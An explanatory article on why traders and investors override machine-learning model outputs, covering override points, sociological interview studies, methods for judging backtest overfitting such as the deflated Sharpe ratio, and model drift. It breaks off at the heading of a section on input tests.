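# The ML-practice gap in finance: why traders override machine-learning outputs and what regulators require

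## What the gap is and where people step in

Investment firms use machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data, to forecast prices, choose holdings and place trades. The people who run the money often depart from the model's output, buying less than it implies or nothing at all. The ML-practice gap is the difference between what a model outputs and what traders or investors decide. Sociologists have studied it mostly through interviews, because trading firms guard their algorithms closely. It also concerns regulators, since some rules require firms to keep a person in a position to intervene. Many firms only partly understand their own systems. In a 2024 Bank of England survey that Svetlova and Arnoldi cite in *The end of theory?* (2026), about 75% of financial companies used AI, but only 34% of firms claimed to understand the AI they used completely.

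### From forecast to order

In an invented example, a fund with €500 million in European shares uses a model to forecast each company's return over the coming month. One evening, the model forecasts that a mid-sized maker of industrial pumps will return two percentage points more than the market, so the fund's software proposes a holding of 3% of the fund, or €15 million. The next morning, the portfolio manager, who is responsible for the fund's holdings, reads in the trade press that the executive behind the company's best-selling line is leaving. The model's data doesn't cover such departures. She cuts the purchase to €5 million, and the gap on this trade is the €10 million difference between the proposed purchase and the actual one. Svetlova and Arnoldi give the departure of a key executive as an example of what a model that learns from past data cannot predict.

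The manager stepped in at one of several possible points. The times below belong to the invented fund, which trades once a month.

| Stage | What happens | What a person can do | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Software collects prices, company accounts and other inputs | Remove a faulty figure or add a source | Hours for a faulty figure, weeks for a new source |
| Forecast | The model computes an expected return for each company | Reject the forecast or take the model out of use | Overnight |
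| Portfolio | An optimiser, a program that weighs expected return against risk and cost, sets the size of each holding | Cap, cut or cancel a holding | An hour or two before orders go out |
| Order | The trading system turns the holding into an instruction to buy | Change the size, the timing or the highest acceptable price | Minutes |
| Execution | An algorithm splits the instruction into small orders and sends them to the exchange | Pause it, or cancel whatever has not yet traded | Seconds for one small order, the rest of the day for the remainder |

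Besides the manager's check at the order stage, firms set automatic limits on orders, called pre-trade controls. A trader can dismiss a soft block but not a hard one.

In faster trading, people can set limits beforehand and ask questions afterwards, but they don't have time to weigh each order. Hansen and Borch (2021), in *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine-learning-driven finance*, interviewed the head of a risk team at a European clearing bank, a bank that settles its clients' trades and finances their positions. His clients' machines could send a few hundred orders per second. At 300 a second, a person who needs ten seconds to notice a fault and react will be 3,000 orders late. His team therefore built a neural network, a model made of many connected layers of simple calculations, to detect trading that differed from a client's past pattern. He gave the example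 of a client who normally makes one trade a second and suddenly makes ten thousand. A person would then phone the client to ask whether something had gone wrong or the strategy had changed.

The manager of the pump trade had a specific reason to doubt the model, but often the doubt is more general and starts with the model's record. Before a firm uses a model, its researchers run a backtest, which simulates how the strategy would have performed on past data. They usually summarize the result as a Sharpe ratio, the annualized average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns. For a live model, they can compute the information coefficient, the correlation between forecast returns and the returns that follow. Even with good scores, tonight's forecast may be unreliable. The model may be overfitted, meaning it learned random noise in its training data as if it were a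 lasting pattern, in which case the backtest overstates what the strategy will earn. The live data or the relationship the model learned may also have changed since training, causing a loss of accuracy that practitioners call model drift.

The manager's decision was an override, a human decision that replaces or reverses a particular model output. If she had instead expected a slump in industrial orders and cut the fund's holdings in every engineering company by a third, that would have been a qualitative overlay, a judgement-based adjustment on top of the model's output, often to many positions at once. A plausibility check comes earlier and tests an output against domain knowledge before anyone acts on it. An output that passes goes through unchanged. The emergency stop, or kill function, cancels all of an algorithm's outstanding orders at once. A person can use it simply because the algorithm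 is sending unintended orders, without having a view on the investments themselves.

### Three scenarios for models and theory

In an essay published in February 2026, Svetlova and Arnoldi, of the University of Twente and Aarhus University, describe the ML-practice gap as a disconnect between the output of machine-learning models and the practical decisions of human traders or investors. In their account, people who realise that a model has overfitted or drifted may routinely override it, either on the basis of their own experience or because regulators require it. They held 22 semi-structured interviews with people in investments, commercial banking, credit services, central banking and financial analysis. They also spent 75 hours at industry conferences and exhibitions, observing and talking informally with people from the business.

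Besides human correction, Svetlova and Arnoldi found a pattern in which firms use machine learning without any financial theory. When they asked which theories had gone into the algorithms, some interviewees seemed puzzled. An AI developer at a large investment bank replied that he did not know the traditional financial models because he was a computer scientist with no training in finance or economics. At one investment bank, the AI developers worked in a separate unit from the quants, the mathematically trained staff who build conventional financial models, and the two groups shared little knowledge.

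Other practitioners combine machine learning with theory. They might start with factors, which are company characteristics that academic research has linked to share returns, and use AI only to group similar ones, keeping an economic reason for each. For example, they attribute momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well, to investor inertia. Israel, Kelly and Moskowitz (2020), in *Can Machines “Learn” Finance?*, similarly treat economic theory and human expertise as important for success with machine learning in asset management. Svetlova and Arnoldi also cite the financial researcher Marcos López de Prado, who argues that a model without theory cannot deal with rare extreme events or answer "why" questions.

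The interviews provide less evidence of human correction than the definition suggests. One interviewee described scenario analysis from which people can "take whatever economic intuition story they want". Another had watched professionals construct explanations after the fact for correlations that nobody could account for. Neither described anyone reversing a trade. Such explanations may help a manager accept an output she does not understand as easily as they help her reject one.

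Svetlova and Arnoldi expect theory-free use to prevail, and human correction and combination with theory to take hold only in smaller, specific domains. They expect this in large part because relying on a model's output is fast and easy, whereas correcting it requires someone to actively question it, and combining a model with theory takes time and money. They also suspect that in many cases the distance between what a model computes and what an expert knows may be too great to bridge. Meanwhile, they argue, expertise is moving from interpreting results to maintaining algorithms by cleaning data and watching accuracy scores. If so, fewer people will know enough to correct outputs well.

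A developer of an AI trading product said, somewhat sarcastically, that if such products complied with regulation, many traders would have the excuse they needed to rely heavily on the output. Regulators ask for human oversight, which means that someone is assigned and able to understand, monitor, correct and stop an automated system. If the developer is right, compliance could instead increase automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. This is only one developer's prediction about his customers, but it deserves attention because he sells to them.

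One bank in the interviews, however, tried to build AI models for credit decisions, gave up, and went back to rule-based systems, with AI for the simplest cases and people for the complicated ones. Others in the sample also preferred to keep machine learning for standardised tasks such as compliance checks. When firms limit machine learning in this way, the gap closes because the hard decisions don't involve model output.

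Twenty-two interviews can show that a practice exists but not how common it is. This sample also mixes jobs that differ in ways that matter here. A credit officer reviewing a loan application has more time than a trader with an order in the market, and works under different rules. Svetlova and Arnoldi list the sectors without a count for each, so it is unclear how many of the 22 ever had a trade to override. They observed settings where firms present themselves to one another, not trading desks. They call the study exploratory and ask for deep ethnographic work on particular areas of finance, so their forecast is best read as an informed opinion about the direction of change.

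### Overriding before machine learning

Investors were correcting models long before those models learned from data. Svetlova (2015), in *Modeling as a Case for the Empirical Philosophy of Science*, draws on 28 interviews with investment professionals at German and Swiss asset managers and banks, and on three months of observation in the portfolio management department of a private investment bank in Zurich. Much of her material concerns the discounted cash flow model, a standard way to value a company. The model adds up the cash that the company should generate in future years, after marking down each year's amount because money that arrives later is worth less today. If the cash flow grows forever at a steady rate, the sum reduces to:

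value = next year's cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

With a cash flow of €10 million, a discount rate of 8% and growth of 3%, a company is worth €200 million. At 4% growth it is worth €250 million, a quarter more. Nobody can observe the growth rate or the discount rate directly, and both rest on further guesses about sales, profit margins and investment. Svetlova calls such models under-constrained, meaning that the formula leaves a great deal for the user to decide.

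Svetlova found that each investor settled on a personal version of the model and then kept it stable. When the result clashed with their own view of the company, investors followed that view and mostly left the model's inputs unchanged. They said that they "overlaid" the result, and Svetlova adopted the term for both corrections to a single valuation and broader adjustments. Many told her that they did not trust the models' calculations at all, but they kept using them because even a flawed model could give the decision a structure.

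Svetlova and Dirksen (2014), in *Models at Work*, explain why a fixed model can be useful to people who do not believe it. Markets change faster than anyone can rebuild a model, but a stable model gives its user a benchmark for seeing those changes. They compare someone who keeps adjusting the model to a captain who picks up different binoculars every time he looks out. Wansleben's *Consistent forecasting vs. anchoring of market stories* (2014) found that currency analysts used model results similarly, as anchors for a story about where the market was going rather than as final forecasts. A trader told the magazine Logic that portfolio rules had defined a portfolio completely, but that in practice investors used the output as a baseline.

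Well before machine learning, traders did follow some models. Svetlova cites the history of the Black-Scholes formula for pricing options. Traders doubted it at first but came to believe in it and trade by it, and for a time market prices moved close to the calculated ones.

### A model with no theory to dispute

The investors in Svetlova's study could challenge the assumptions behind a valuation. Someone who thought €250 million was too high could ask for evidence for the 4% growth rate. They couldn't challenge a neural network's output this way, because none of the network's many numerical weights stands for growth or profit margins. Svetlova and Arnoldi concede that the older theories were unrealistic too, but each named a mechanism. Portfolio theory explains why diversification reduces risk, even if no investor behaves quite as the theory assumes, and a person who knows the explanation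 can judge when it might fail.

Explanation tools such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output, help only partly. One of Svetlova and Arnoldi's interviewees gave an example from credit scoring, where the explanation for a refusal might be "length of employment". This explanation identifies the factor but not its direction, so the applicant cannot tell whether they have been in the job too briefly, which might suggest a risk of dismissal, or too long, which might suggest poor prospects of a pay rise. People use their imagination to fill in the rest.

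The manager of the pump trade can therefore disagree with the model only by bringing in a fact from outside, as she did, or by distrusting the model as a whole. She cannot say that it has the growth rate wrong. Even the outside fact is hard to use. If rumours of the departure had already pushed the share price down, and the model takes recent prices as an input, the forecast may reflect part of what she knows, and she cannot easily find out how much.

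Firms have responded by having this argument earlier, before a model starts trading. A quant at a large British hedge fund told Hansen and Borch about a model that had done well in a ten-year backtest. Senior management refused to trade on it because nobody could explain where its predictions came from. "It was the best we had ever done," the quant said. This was not an override in the strict sense, because management rejected the whole model, rather than a particular output, before its first trade. Such caution may cost firms money, although a ten-year backtest is weak evidence that the model would have been profitable.

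Their other interviews suggest that this reluctance was widespread. Hansen and Borch worked with a team that interviewed 182 market participants between late 2017 and late 2020, and based their analysis on the 45 who had applied machine learning to investment, trading or risk management. Traders and portfolio managers tended to be uneasy with models they could not follow. A quant at an American hedge fund said they would never put money on one, and that linear regression, which fits a straight-line relation between inputs and outcome, would always be around because it is intuitive. Many quants deliberately kept their models simple, a preference Hansen had examined in *The virtue of simplicity* (2020). With a simple model, traders again have something they can dispute, but they miss any patterns that only a complex model can find.

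### Who may override

Who corrects a model depends only partly on individual temperament. Svetlova and Dirksen stress that the organisation decides whether users must implement a model's results strictly or have some freedom. They describe attitudes ranging from "quantitative enthusiasm" to "quantitative skepticism", which can differ between departments of the same bank.

*Model Talk* (Hansen, 2021) applies the same idea to algorithmic trading, using interviews with data scientists, software developers, traders and portfolio managers. It distinguishes three calculative cultures, or sets of norms and practices for using data and models. These categories describe attitudes, and the permissions to override that go with them must be inferred.

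In the idealistic culture, people trust models completely, so they would see a manager who cut the pump purchase as getting in the way. Staff would intervene only when a data feed broke or an algorithm ran out of control. In the pragmatic culture, people start out sceptical of models' accuracy, so the cut is ordinary work, and a manager who approved every proposal would have to explain why. Pragmatic idealists doubt a model at the early stage and trust it from implementation onwards. They would expect someone to point out before launch that the data contain nothing about executives, and would consider the objection too late on the morning of the trade.

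There is a good case for this last arrangement. If nobody touches the live output, the firm can see what the model earns by itself, and nobody can cut a position out of nervousness and justify it as judgement. But the firm approves the model using evidence from before the launch. If the market then changes, that evidence may no longer justify trusting the model, yet the rule against interference still applies, so the firm depends heavily on noticing drift.

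Hansen also argues that complex machine-learning models change the dynamics within these cultures and displace human judgement in quantitative finance. This counts against the idea that traders everywhere routinely override their models. It agrees with what Svetlova and Arnoldi expect, and it comes from people closer to the trading. Borch goes further in *Trading Beyond Understanding*, a book that the University of Copenhagen (2026) presented in June. After more than a decade of fieldwork, he describes "trading automatons", semi-independent systems that learn from markets and act on their own. In the firms he describes, people build the models that generate trading strategies, which human experts once crafted themselves.

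People may still exercise judgement even when they no longer decide individual trades. The managers who refused the hedge fund's best model used a good deal of it, months or years before any single order. Hansen and Borch found that the firms entirely committed to complex models were a smaller group, and that most traders and portfolio managers outside it remained wary. Their fieldwork ended in 2020, and Borch's later account suggests that more trading is now done the way the committed firms do it. Unlike a manager who has an hour to reconsider a purchase of pump shares, staff at those firms choose the data, approve the model and decide when to switch it off.

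## Judging how much of a backtest is overfitting

A firm that settles its arguments about a model before launch relies heavily on the backtest, so someone has to judge how much of the reported return was luck. Suppose the researchers at the invented fund tried 100 versions of their forecasting model on five years of data and kept the one with the highest Sharpe ratio, 1.3. If all 100 versions were worthless, the best of them would still have a backtested Sharpe ratio of about 1.13 on average. Both figures are higher than the Sharpe ratio of an S&P 500 index fund, which *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gençay, 2026) reports as 0.98 in 2017–2021 and 0.67 in 2022–2025.

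### Weak signals, short histories and many attempts

Machine learning works best with plentiful examples and strong patterns, and financial forecasting usually has neither. A fund that forecasts monthly returns has only 120 dates in ten years of data, and it can't collect more from the same period. It can add companies, but shares tend to rise and fall together, so 500 companies in one month carry much less information than 500 independent examples would.

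The patterns are also weak. In *Quant-Arena*, Qian, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had nine AI models build rankings of Chinese shares and measured how well each ranking matched later returns. The average daily correlation, a rank-based version of the information coefficient, ranged from −0.04 to 0.10. Even a correlation of 0.10 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the ranking of returns. A flexible model can easily find noise in past data that correlates more strongly with returns.

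It takes years to tell a weak strategy from a worthless one. The standard error of a worthless strategy's measured Sharpe ratio is about 1 ÷ √years, or 0.45 after five years. Gençay calculates that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs roughly eleven years of new data before its measured ratio is two standard errors above zero. For a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) gives a figure of 43 years. Using daily instead of monthly returns hardly helps, because the error depends on the number of years, as Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) show in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*. Very fast trading firms can get enough evidence in a few months, because they make thousands of trades a day, and a small edge on each can produce a very high annual Sharpe ratio.

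Researchers can also try many strategies on the same history. Bailey and colleagues describe a popular rule of owning a share whenever its average price over the last few days exceeds its average over a longer period. If both periods can be anything up to 100 days, the rule has 4,950 versions. The researcher can also vary the size of each position, the loss at which to sell and the longest time to hold, or adjust the rule until it avoids particular trades that lost money. *Towards Autonomous Formulaic Alpha Discovery* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the measured score of any such candidate as its true usefulness plus an error. A researcher who picks the highest score therefore tends to pick a candidate whose error was large and positive.

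### The best of many worthless strategies

The size of this effect is predictable. If N independent strategies have no skill and their returns follow a bell curve, Bailey and colleagues show that the best Sharpe ratio among them will on average be about:

expected best = [(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))] ÷ √years

Z⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Z⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. The constants are γ, about 0.577, and e, about 2.718. For 100 strategies, the two Z⁻¹ terms are 2.33 and 2.68. Their weighted average is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or 2.53. Dividing by the square root of five years gives 1.13.

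| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best, 1 year of data | 5 years | 10 years | Years of data that keep it at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 1.03 | 10.6 |

Bailey and colleagues call the last column the minimum backtest length. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts adds only 0.33 to the expected best Sharpe ratio over five years. Most of the increase comes from the first few dozen attempts, which a researcher can run in an afternoon without thinking of them as a search. The British hedge fund whose managers rejected an unexplained model had ten years of data, so 100 attempts at a worthless model would have produced an expected best Sharpe ratio of about 0.80.

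Firms usually guard against overfitting by holding back part of the data and testing the chosen strategy on it. Bailey and colleagues object that this ignores how many strategies the researcher tried. A researcher who dislikes the result can also change the strategy and test again, but the held-back data are then no longer new. Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish how it performed over the following six months.

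### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned the luck benchmark into a test that also allows for returns that do not follow a bell curve. It has four steps:

1. Count every strategy tried, and measure the standard deviation of their Sharpe ratios.
2. Multiply that standard deviation by the expression in square brackets above. The result, SR₀, is the Sharpe ratio to expect from the luckiest of N worthless strategies.
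3. Subtract SR₀ from the reported Sharpe ratio and divide by the standard error.
4. Convert the answer into a probability using the bell curve. Gençay requires at least 0.95.

As a formula, with both Sharpe ratios stated per period rather than per year, this is:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) ÷ 4 × SR²)]

T is the number of returns and Φ is the bell curve's cumulative probability. Skewness is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and kurtosis is high when extreme returns of either kind are common. Negative skewness and high kurtosis both make the divisor larger, which lowers the probability for a strategy that beats the benchmark. This matters for strategies that earn a little almost every month and occasionally lose a lot, because their Sharpe ratios look excellent until a large loss occurs.

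Gençay applied the test to a search in which OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 composed 100 strategies for trading shares in 453 large American companies. With the other strategies in the experiment, the log held 102 trials. The best strategy traded against recent price moves and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 over 2017–2021, compared with a luck benchmark of 1.21. The difference of 0.48 is about 1.07 standard errors on five years of data, which gives a probability of 0.86, so the strategy failed the test. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.18 over the next four years, which the search had not used.

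The hypothetical fund's Sharpe ratio of 1.3 does worse. If the Sharpe ratios of its 100 versions varied about as much as they would by luck alone, the probability is roughly 0.65. The best version would have needed a Sharpe ratio of about 1.87 to reach 0.95.

All this depends on N, which is hard to determine. The versions of a moving-average rule mostly buy and sell the same shares on the same days, so they amount to far fewer than 4,950 independent attempts. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) grouped 2,304 trials into 9 clusters of similar strategies and used 9 as N. This gave a benchmark Sharpe ratio of 0.11 per month, above the observed 0.09, and a probability of 0.40. With N at 2,304 and the same spread of Sharpe ratios, the benchmark would have been about 0.25. The strategy failed either way, but in some cases a researcher's choice of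 clustering can determine whether a strategy passes.

The benchmark is very high when the test period is short. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) counted 545 logged trials and had 139 days of test data. For one of its strategies, the benchmark was 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 per year. Few genuinely profitable strategies could pass, so a failure mostly means that the record is too short.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

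*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, by Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, estimates how often the best strategy found in a search would perform below the median on other data. The method needs the return history of every candidate strategy, including the rejected ones. In Gençay's version, the analyst cuts the history into 16 blocks, finds the candidate with the best Sharpe ratio on 8 of them, and ranks it against the others on the remaining 8. The analyst repeats this for all 12,870 ways to choose 8 blocks from 16. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these splits in which the selected candidate ranks in the bottom half on the remaining blocks.

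This share was 0.83 in a search over nine versions of classic stock-picking rules and 0.80 in an AI agent's search among 39 exchange-traded funds. The Sharpe ratio of the agent's best strategy fell, as expected, from 0.37 to −0.23 on later data.

But the share was only 0.01 for the GPT-4.1 search whose winner fell from 1.69 to 0.18. That strategy still ranked above most of the others, which were mostly losing money. A reviewer who sees only a low probability of overfitting can therefore approve a strategy that earns almost nothing.

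Neither statistic detects a backtest that uses information from the future. Gençay gave one strategy the next day's return as an input, and it had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 and a deflated Sharpe probability of 1.00. Its Sharpe ratio was even higher on the held-out years, at 51.5, because they contained the same error. Real leaks are usually subtler and produce more believable results. For example, company accounts may be dated to the end of the quarter instead of the day they were published. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) warns that the same strategy can also have materially different Sharpe ratios in different backtest engines, even after it has passed every correction for multiple tests.

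### What happened to the winners

Gençay's experiments allow a direct comparison between the years used to choose a strategy and the years that followed.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio when chosen | Sharpe ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Best of GPT-4.1's search, US shares | 1.69 | 0.18 |
| Best of Claude Sonnet 5's search, US shares | 0.44 | −0.33 |
| AI agent's best, 39 funds | 0.37 | −0.23 |
| A human trader's own system, gold | 0.33 | −0.12 |
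| S&P 500 index fund, 2017–2021 then 2022–2025 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| S&P 500 index fund, 2007–2016 then 2017–2025 | 0.42 | 0.85 |

All four active strategies did worse afterwards. The index fund did worse in one comparison and better in the other, as expected, since nobody had selected it for its score. The human trader was Gençay, whose system made 34% in the first decade and then lost 13% over nine years in which holding gold returned 257%.

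Deflation can also reject strategies that go on to make money. In five separate searches with a smaller budget, GPT-4.1 chose the same family of strategies each time. All five winners were profitable in 2022–2025, with Sharpe ratios from 0.59 to 0.70, but none passed the deflated test. The index fund's Sharpe ratio was 0.67 over the same years, so the winners may have gained little beyond the general rise in the market. Profit alone is poor evidence, since a portfolio with random weights made 23% over nine years in another experiment.

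These results come from a preprint by one independent researcher, and the later performance was also simulated, on years that the search hadn't seen. A live fund, unlike a simulated one, moves prices when it trades and competes with others who have found the same pattern. The list of American companies was current, so it left out most of those that had failed during the period. Gençay argues that this makes the active strategies look better than they were, so their failure is more convincing. In 2025 work that Gençay cites, Li and colleagues tested other researchers' published language-model strategies over two decades and more than a hundred securities, and also found that the reported advantages shrank substantially.

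Products that investors could buy provide some evidence. Risk.net's undated article *A fool's gold (or data) mine* reports that banks had withdrawn two in five of their risk premia products, which package rule-based strategies for clients. Banks also withdraw products that don't sell, so overfitting explains an unknown part of that figure.

### Simple models, complex models

Some quants keep their models simple partly to avoid overfitting. In his 2020 interviews, Hansen found that their rule of thumb was Ockham's razor, the principle of adding nothing unnecessary. They used it to prevent excess complexity and to keep some human control over the result. They didn't expect to account for every detail of a learning algorithm. For them, understanding a model, or having a "feel" for it, meant grasping its basic logic and being able to interpret its output.

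Commercial pressure limits how carefully people check their models. At a London conference in 2018, Hansen heard a data scientist from a Dutch clearing bank present a model for detecting anomalies. Someone asked why the team had run only limited tests. "Because it works. And I have deadlines too!" the presenter replied. Simple models may appeal partly because they are easier to check under a deadline.

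Israel and colleagues describe the trade-off similarly, saying that small models are rigid and oversimplified but can work with small data sets. One of them, Bryan Kelly of Yale and the investment firm AQR, has since become the best-known advocate of complex models. With Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou, he argued that return forecasts improve as models become more complex, even when a model has far more inputs than past observations to train on. They called this the virtue of complexity.

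A model with more adjustable weights than observations can reproduce its training data perfectly, noise included. But many different settings of the weights will do so, and the training method can favour those in which every weight is small. Such a model has much less freedom in practice than its thousands of weights suggest. Kelly and Malamud call the number of weights the model's nominal complexity and its freedom in practice its effective complexity.

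Several papers challenged the result in 2025. LeCompte's *Complexity, or Simplicity?* describes one by Daniel Buncic, who used the original work's data, prediction models and evaluation methods and disputed its finding that the Sharpe ratio rises with complexity. Kelly and Malamud (2025) reply in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* that the criticisms have little bearing on the theory or the evidence. They add new analyses and argue that combining complex models brings further gains.

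Kelly and his co-authors give a theoretical reason why a very large model need not overfit, and their historical results agree with it. Buncic disputes those results using the same data. Reanalyzing the data further is unlikely to settle the matter because both sides already know it well. Forecasts recorded in advance would be better evidence, but collecting enough of them would take a decade or more at the Sharpe ratios common in this field.

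The dispute matters less than it may seem for someone reviewing a backtest, because the luck benchmark rises with the number of strategies tried, regardless of how many weights each one has. A network with a million weights counts as one trial if it was trained once according to a plan written beforehand, while a linear model counts as a thousand if the researcher tried a thousand combinations of inputs. Settling the dispute in favor of complex models would not satisfy Hansen's quants, who also wanted to understand what they were running.

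### When software does the searching

Automated search for trading formulas is older than language models. Yu and colleagues survey methods that use evolutionary algorithms, reinforcement learning or tree search. Language-model agents can also propose an idea, write the strategy, read the backtest and revise, without anyone watching each attempt. The user may then see only the best-performing strategy, whereas a person who spends a week on ten strategies will probably remember all ten.

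Trying many strategies is now very cheap. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026), a follow-up, reports 53 searches of up to a hundred candidates each. A full search cost about $1.80 with GPT-4.1 or $6.80 with Claude Sonnet 5, and took between 28 and 80 minutes. In 16 of the searches, the agent only had to report its best strategy, and it did so every time. In the other 37, the software recalculated the luck benchmark after every attempt and did not certify any strategy that fell below it. Of those 37 searches, 36 ended without a certified strategy.

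The one certified strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.58 on later data, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 1.54. Every other interval in the study also included zero. Most of the searches had about four years of later data, so even a moderately good strategy would usually have an interval that included zero. The study therefore supports the narrower point that an uncorrected search will select a winner whether or not any of the strategies works.

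Agents also repeat themselves, so their attempts are not all independent. Gençay's estimates of the number of effectively independent attempts in a hundred range from 6 to 32. If that range is right, the expected best Sharpe ratio over five years falls from 1.13 to between 0.6 and 0.9. Counting every attempt is the cautious choice, and it prevents the researcher from arguing for a lower number afterwards.

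Newer models have the same problem. Qian and colleagues tested nine, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 3,042 Chinese shares. Each could try at most five candidates on data from 2022 and 2023 before submitting one for a single test on 2024. Of 38 combinations of model and reasoning effort, 13 made money and one beat the market, by 1.4 percentage points. One narrow win in 38 attempts is no evidence of skill, though the market benchmark excluded trading costs, which made it somewhat harder to beat.

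Even five candidates were enough to allow overfitting. Runs that could revise their strategy after seeing results scored 10.4 points higher on the research years than runs with a single attempt, but only 5.7 points higher on 2024. The two scores weight their components differently, so the comparison is rough. The firm behind the benchmark also has a strategy on the public leaderboard, which gives it an interest in how the others score. In all such tests, a recent language model may have read about the held-out years during training, and hiding the price data doesn't remove what it learned.

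Across the 38 runs in the same experiment, the rank correlation, or information coefficient, had almost no relation to portfolio returns, so judging a model by it can be misleading. GLM-5.3 had an average correlation of 0.046 but lost 7.8%. It ranked the whole market slightly better than chance, but its forecasts were poor for the 75 top-ranked shares, the only ones the portfolio held.

### What to ask for and how much to take off

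A reviewer should ask for the complete log of attempts, including abandoned ones, recorded by the software as it ran. The log should include each candidate's returns, because both the spread of Sharpe ratios and the probability of backtest overfitting depend on them. The reviewer also needs to know when anyone first looked at the held-out data, when each input became public, what trading costs were assumed and which backtest engine was used. Researchers who claim to have tested a single idea should be able to produce a document that predates the test. Such an idea faces almost no deflation, since N is 1, but it may still fail, as one of Gençay's own did.

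With N and the length of the backtest, a reader can work out a haircut, meaning the part of the reported Sharpe ratio to disregard. The method comes from Harvey and Liu, and *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) sets out the steps. Multiply the Sharpe ratio by the square root of the number of years and find the probability that luck alone would produce a result at least that far from zero in a single test. Adjust that probability for the number of tests, then convert it back into a Sharpe ratio. The strictest common adjustment, named after Bonferroni, simply multiplies the probability by N. For a five-year backtest it gives:

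| Reported Sharpe ratio | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.19 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| 2.0 | 1.77 | 1.50 | 1.19 |

The discount on a backtest's Sharpe ratio should be smaller for higher ratios, so a flat discount would cut high ratios too much and low ones too little. After 100 attempts, a reported ratio of 2.0 loses a quarter of its value, 1.5 loses about half, and 1.0 loses all of it. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) explains that a high Sharpe ratio is more likely to come from a strategy that really makes money, and a low one is more likely to be a false positive. The adjusted ratio reaches zero when the reported ratio is close to the luck benchmark, near 1.15 for 100 attempts and 1.47 for 1,000.

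If nobody will disclose N, it is reasonable to assume at least 100, because a search of that size costs very little. The 1,000 column is appropriate for a seller who used an automated system, unless the log shows otherwise. The adjusted figure is still not a forecast. GPT-4.1's best strategy was reported at 1.69 after 102 trials. This method lowers that to about 1.08, but the strategy got only 0.18 on later data. The adjusted figure is best treated as close to the most that the backtest can support, with further deductions for costs or data problems.

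The invented fund's Sharpe ratio of 1.3 shrinks to about 0.4 after adjusting for 100 attempts on five years of data. The manager who cut the pump purchase was therefore weighing her news about the executive against a model whose record was modest at best. If the 1.3 had come from a single plan written in advance, she would have had much more reason to leave the order alone.

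## Detecting drift in a live model

Once the hypothetical fund's model is trading, its staff get new evidence about it every day, but most of that evidence is noise. If the model loses money for three months, it may have drifted, its researchers may have overfitted it from the start, or the fund may have been unlucky. The manager usually has to act before anyone can tell which of these happened.

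### Changed inputs and changed relations

Hull, Mishra and Rubtsov, in *Machine Learning*, use the terms data drift and concept drift for changes over time in how a model's inputs relate to its outputs, but it helps to distinguish them. Data drift means that the inputs have moved to values that were rare or absent in the training data, while concept drift means that the same inputs now go with different returns. *Machine Learning* gives the example of a model that works well when interest rates are 3% but may need retraining when they fall to 1%. This begins as data drift, but it is also concept drift if indebted companies react differently to a rate cut at 1% than they did at 3%.

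The pandemic abruptly changed the inputs. Bloomberg's *Renaissance, Two Sigma See Losses as Quant Giants Navigate Chaos* (2020) reported that the CBOE's volatility gauge, which tracks the share-price swings that option traders expect, had averaged 33 since the end of February. That was 14 points above its average over the previous 30 years, so the training data for a model built on those decades contained relatively few comparable days.

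In the summer of 2025, by contrast, markets were calm but the usual relations between companies' traits and their returns failed. MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025’s Quant Fund Wobble* (2025) examines American shares from June 1 to July 25, when the market rose by about 8%. Profitable companies and shares with strong momentum each lagged by roughly 1% a month, while shares that many investors had bet against did well. A model that had learned to buy profitable companies and bet against weak ones could have received familiar inputs and still lost money.

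### How trading erodes a signal

Investors can cause concept drift. AQR, an investment firm, explains that traders who can predict a price rise will buy, and their buying pushes the price up, leaving less of the predicted rise to come. As more traders learn the signal, prices adjust sooner. Image recognition doesn't have this problem because cats don't change when software gets better at recognizing them.

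Suppose a signal predicts that a share will gain 2% over the next month and trading costs 0.4%, leaving a profit of 1.6%. If other funds buy first and move the price by 1.2%, a later buyer earns 0.8% before costs and 0.4% after them. The forecast is still right about the direction, but three-quarters of the profit is gone. Retraining would make the forecast more accurate but wouldn't restore the profit.

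AQR does not measure how quickly this happens. In *Quant Bust 2020*, Kakushadze (2020) writes that the signals machine learning finds are typically weak and short-lived, so firms combine many of them, sometimes millions. He runs a quantitative finance company and used to trade such strategies at a bank.

Popular signals can also cause sudden losses. Funds that follow the same signal own the same shares, so when one fund sells, the others lose money and may have to sell too, as happened in August 2007. Mackenzie (2025) reported that systematic funds, which trade by algorithm, had lost money every day since the start of October 2025. Goldman Sachs attributed the losses to crowded trades and simultaneous selling. Prices may recover once the selling stops, but profits lost to competitors who use a well-known signal are unlikely to return. A fund's daily results can look much the same in both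 cases for the first few weeks.

### Tests on the inputs

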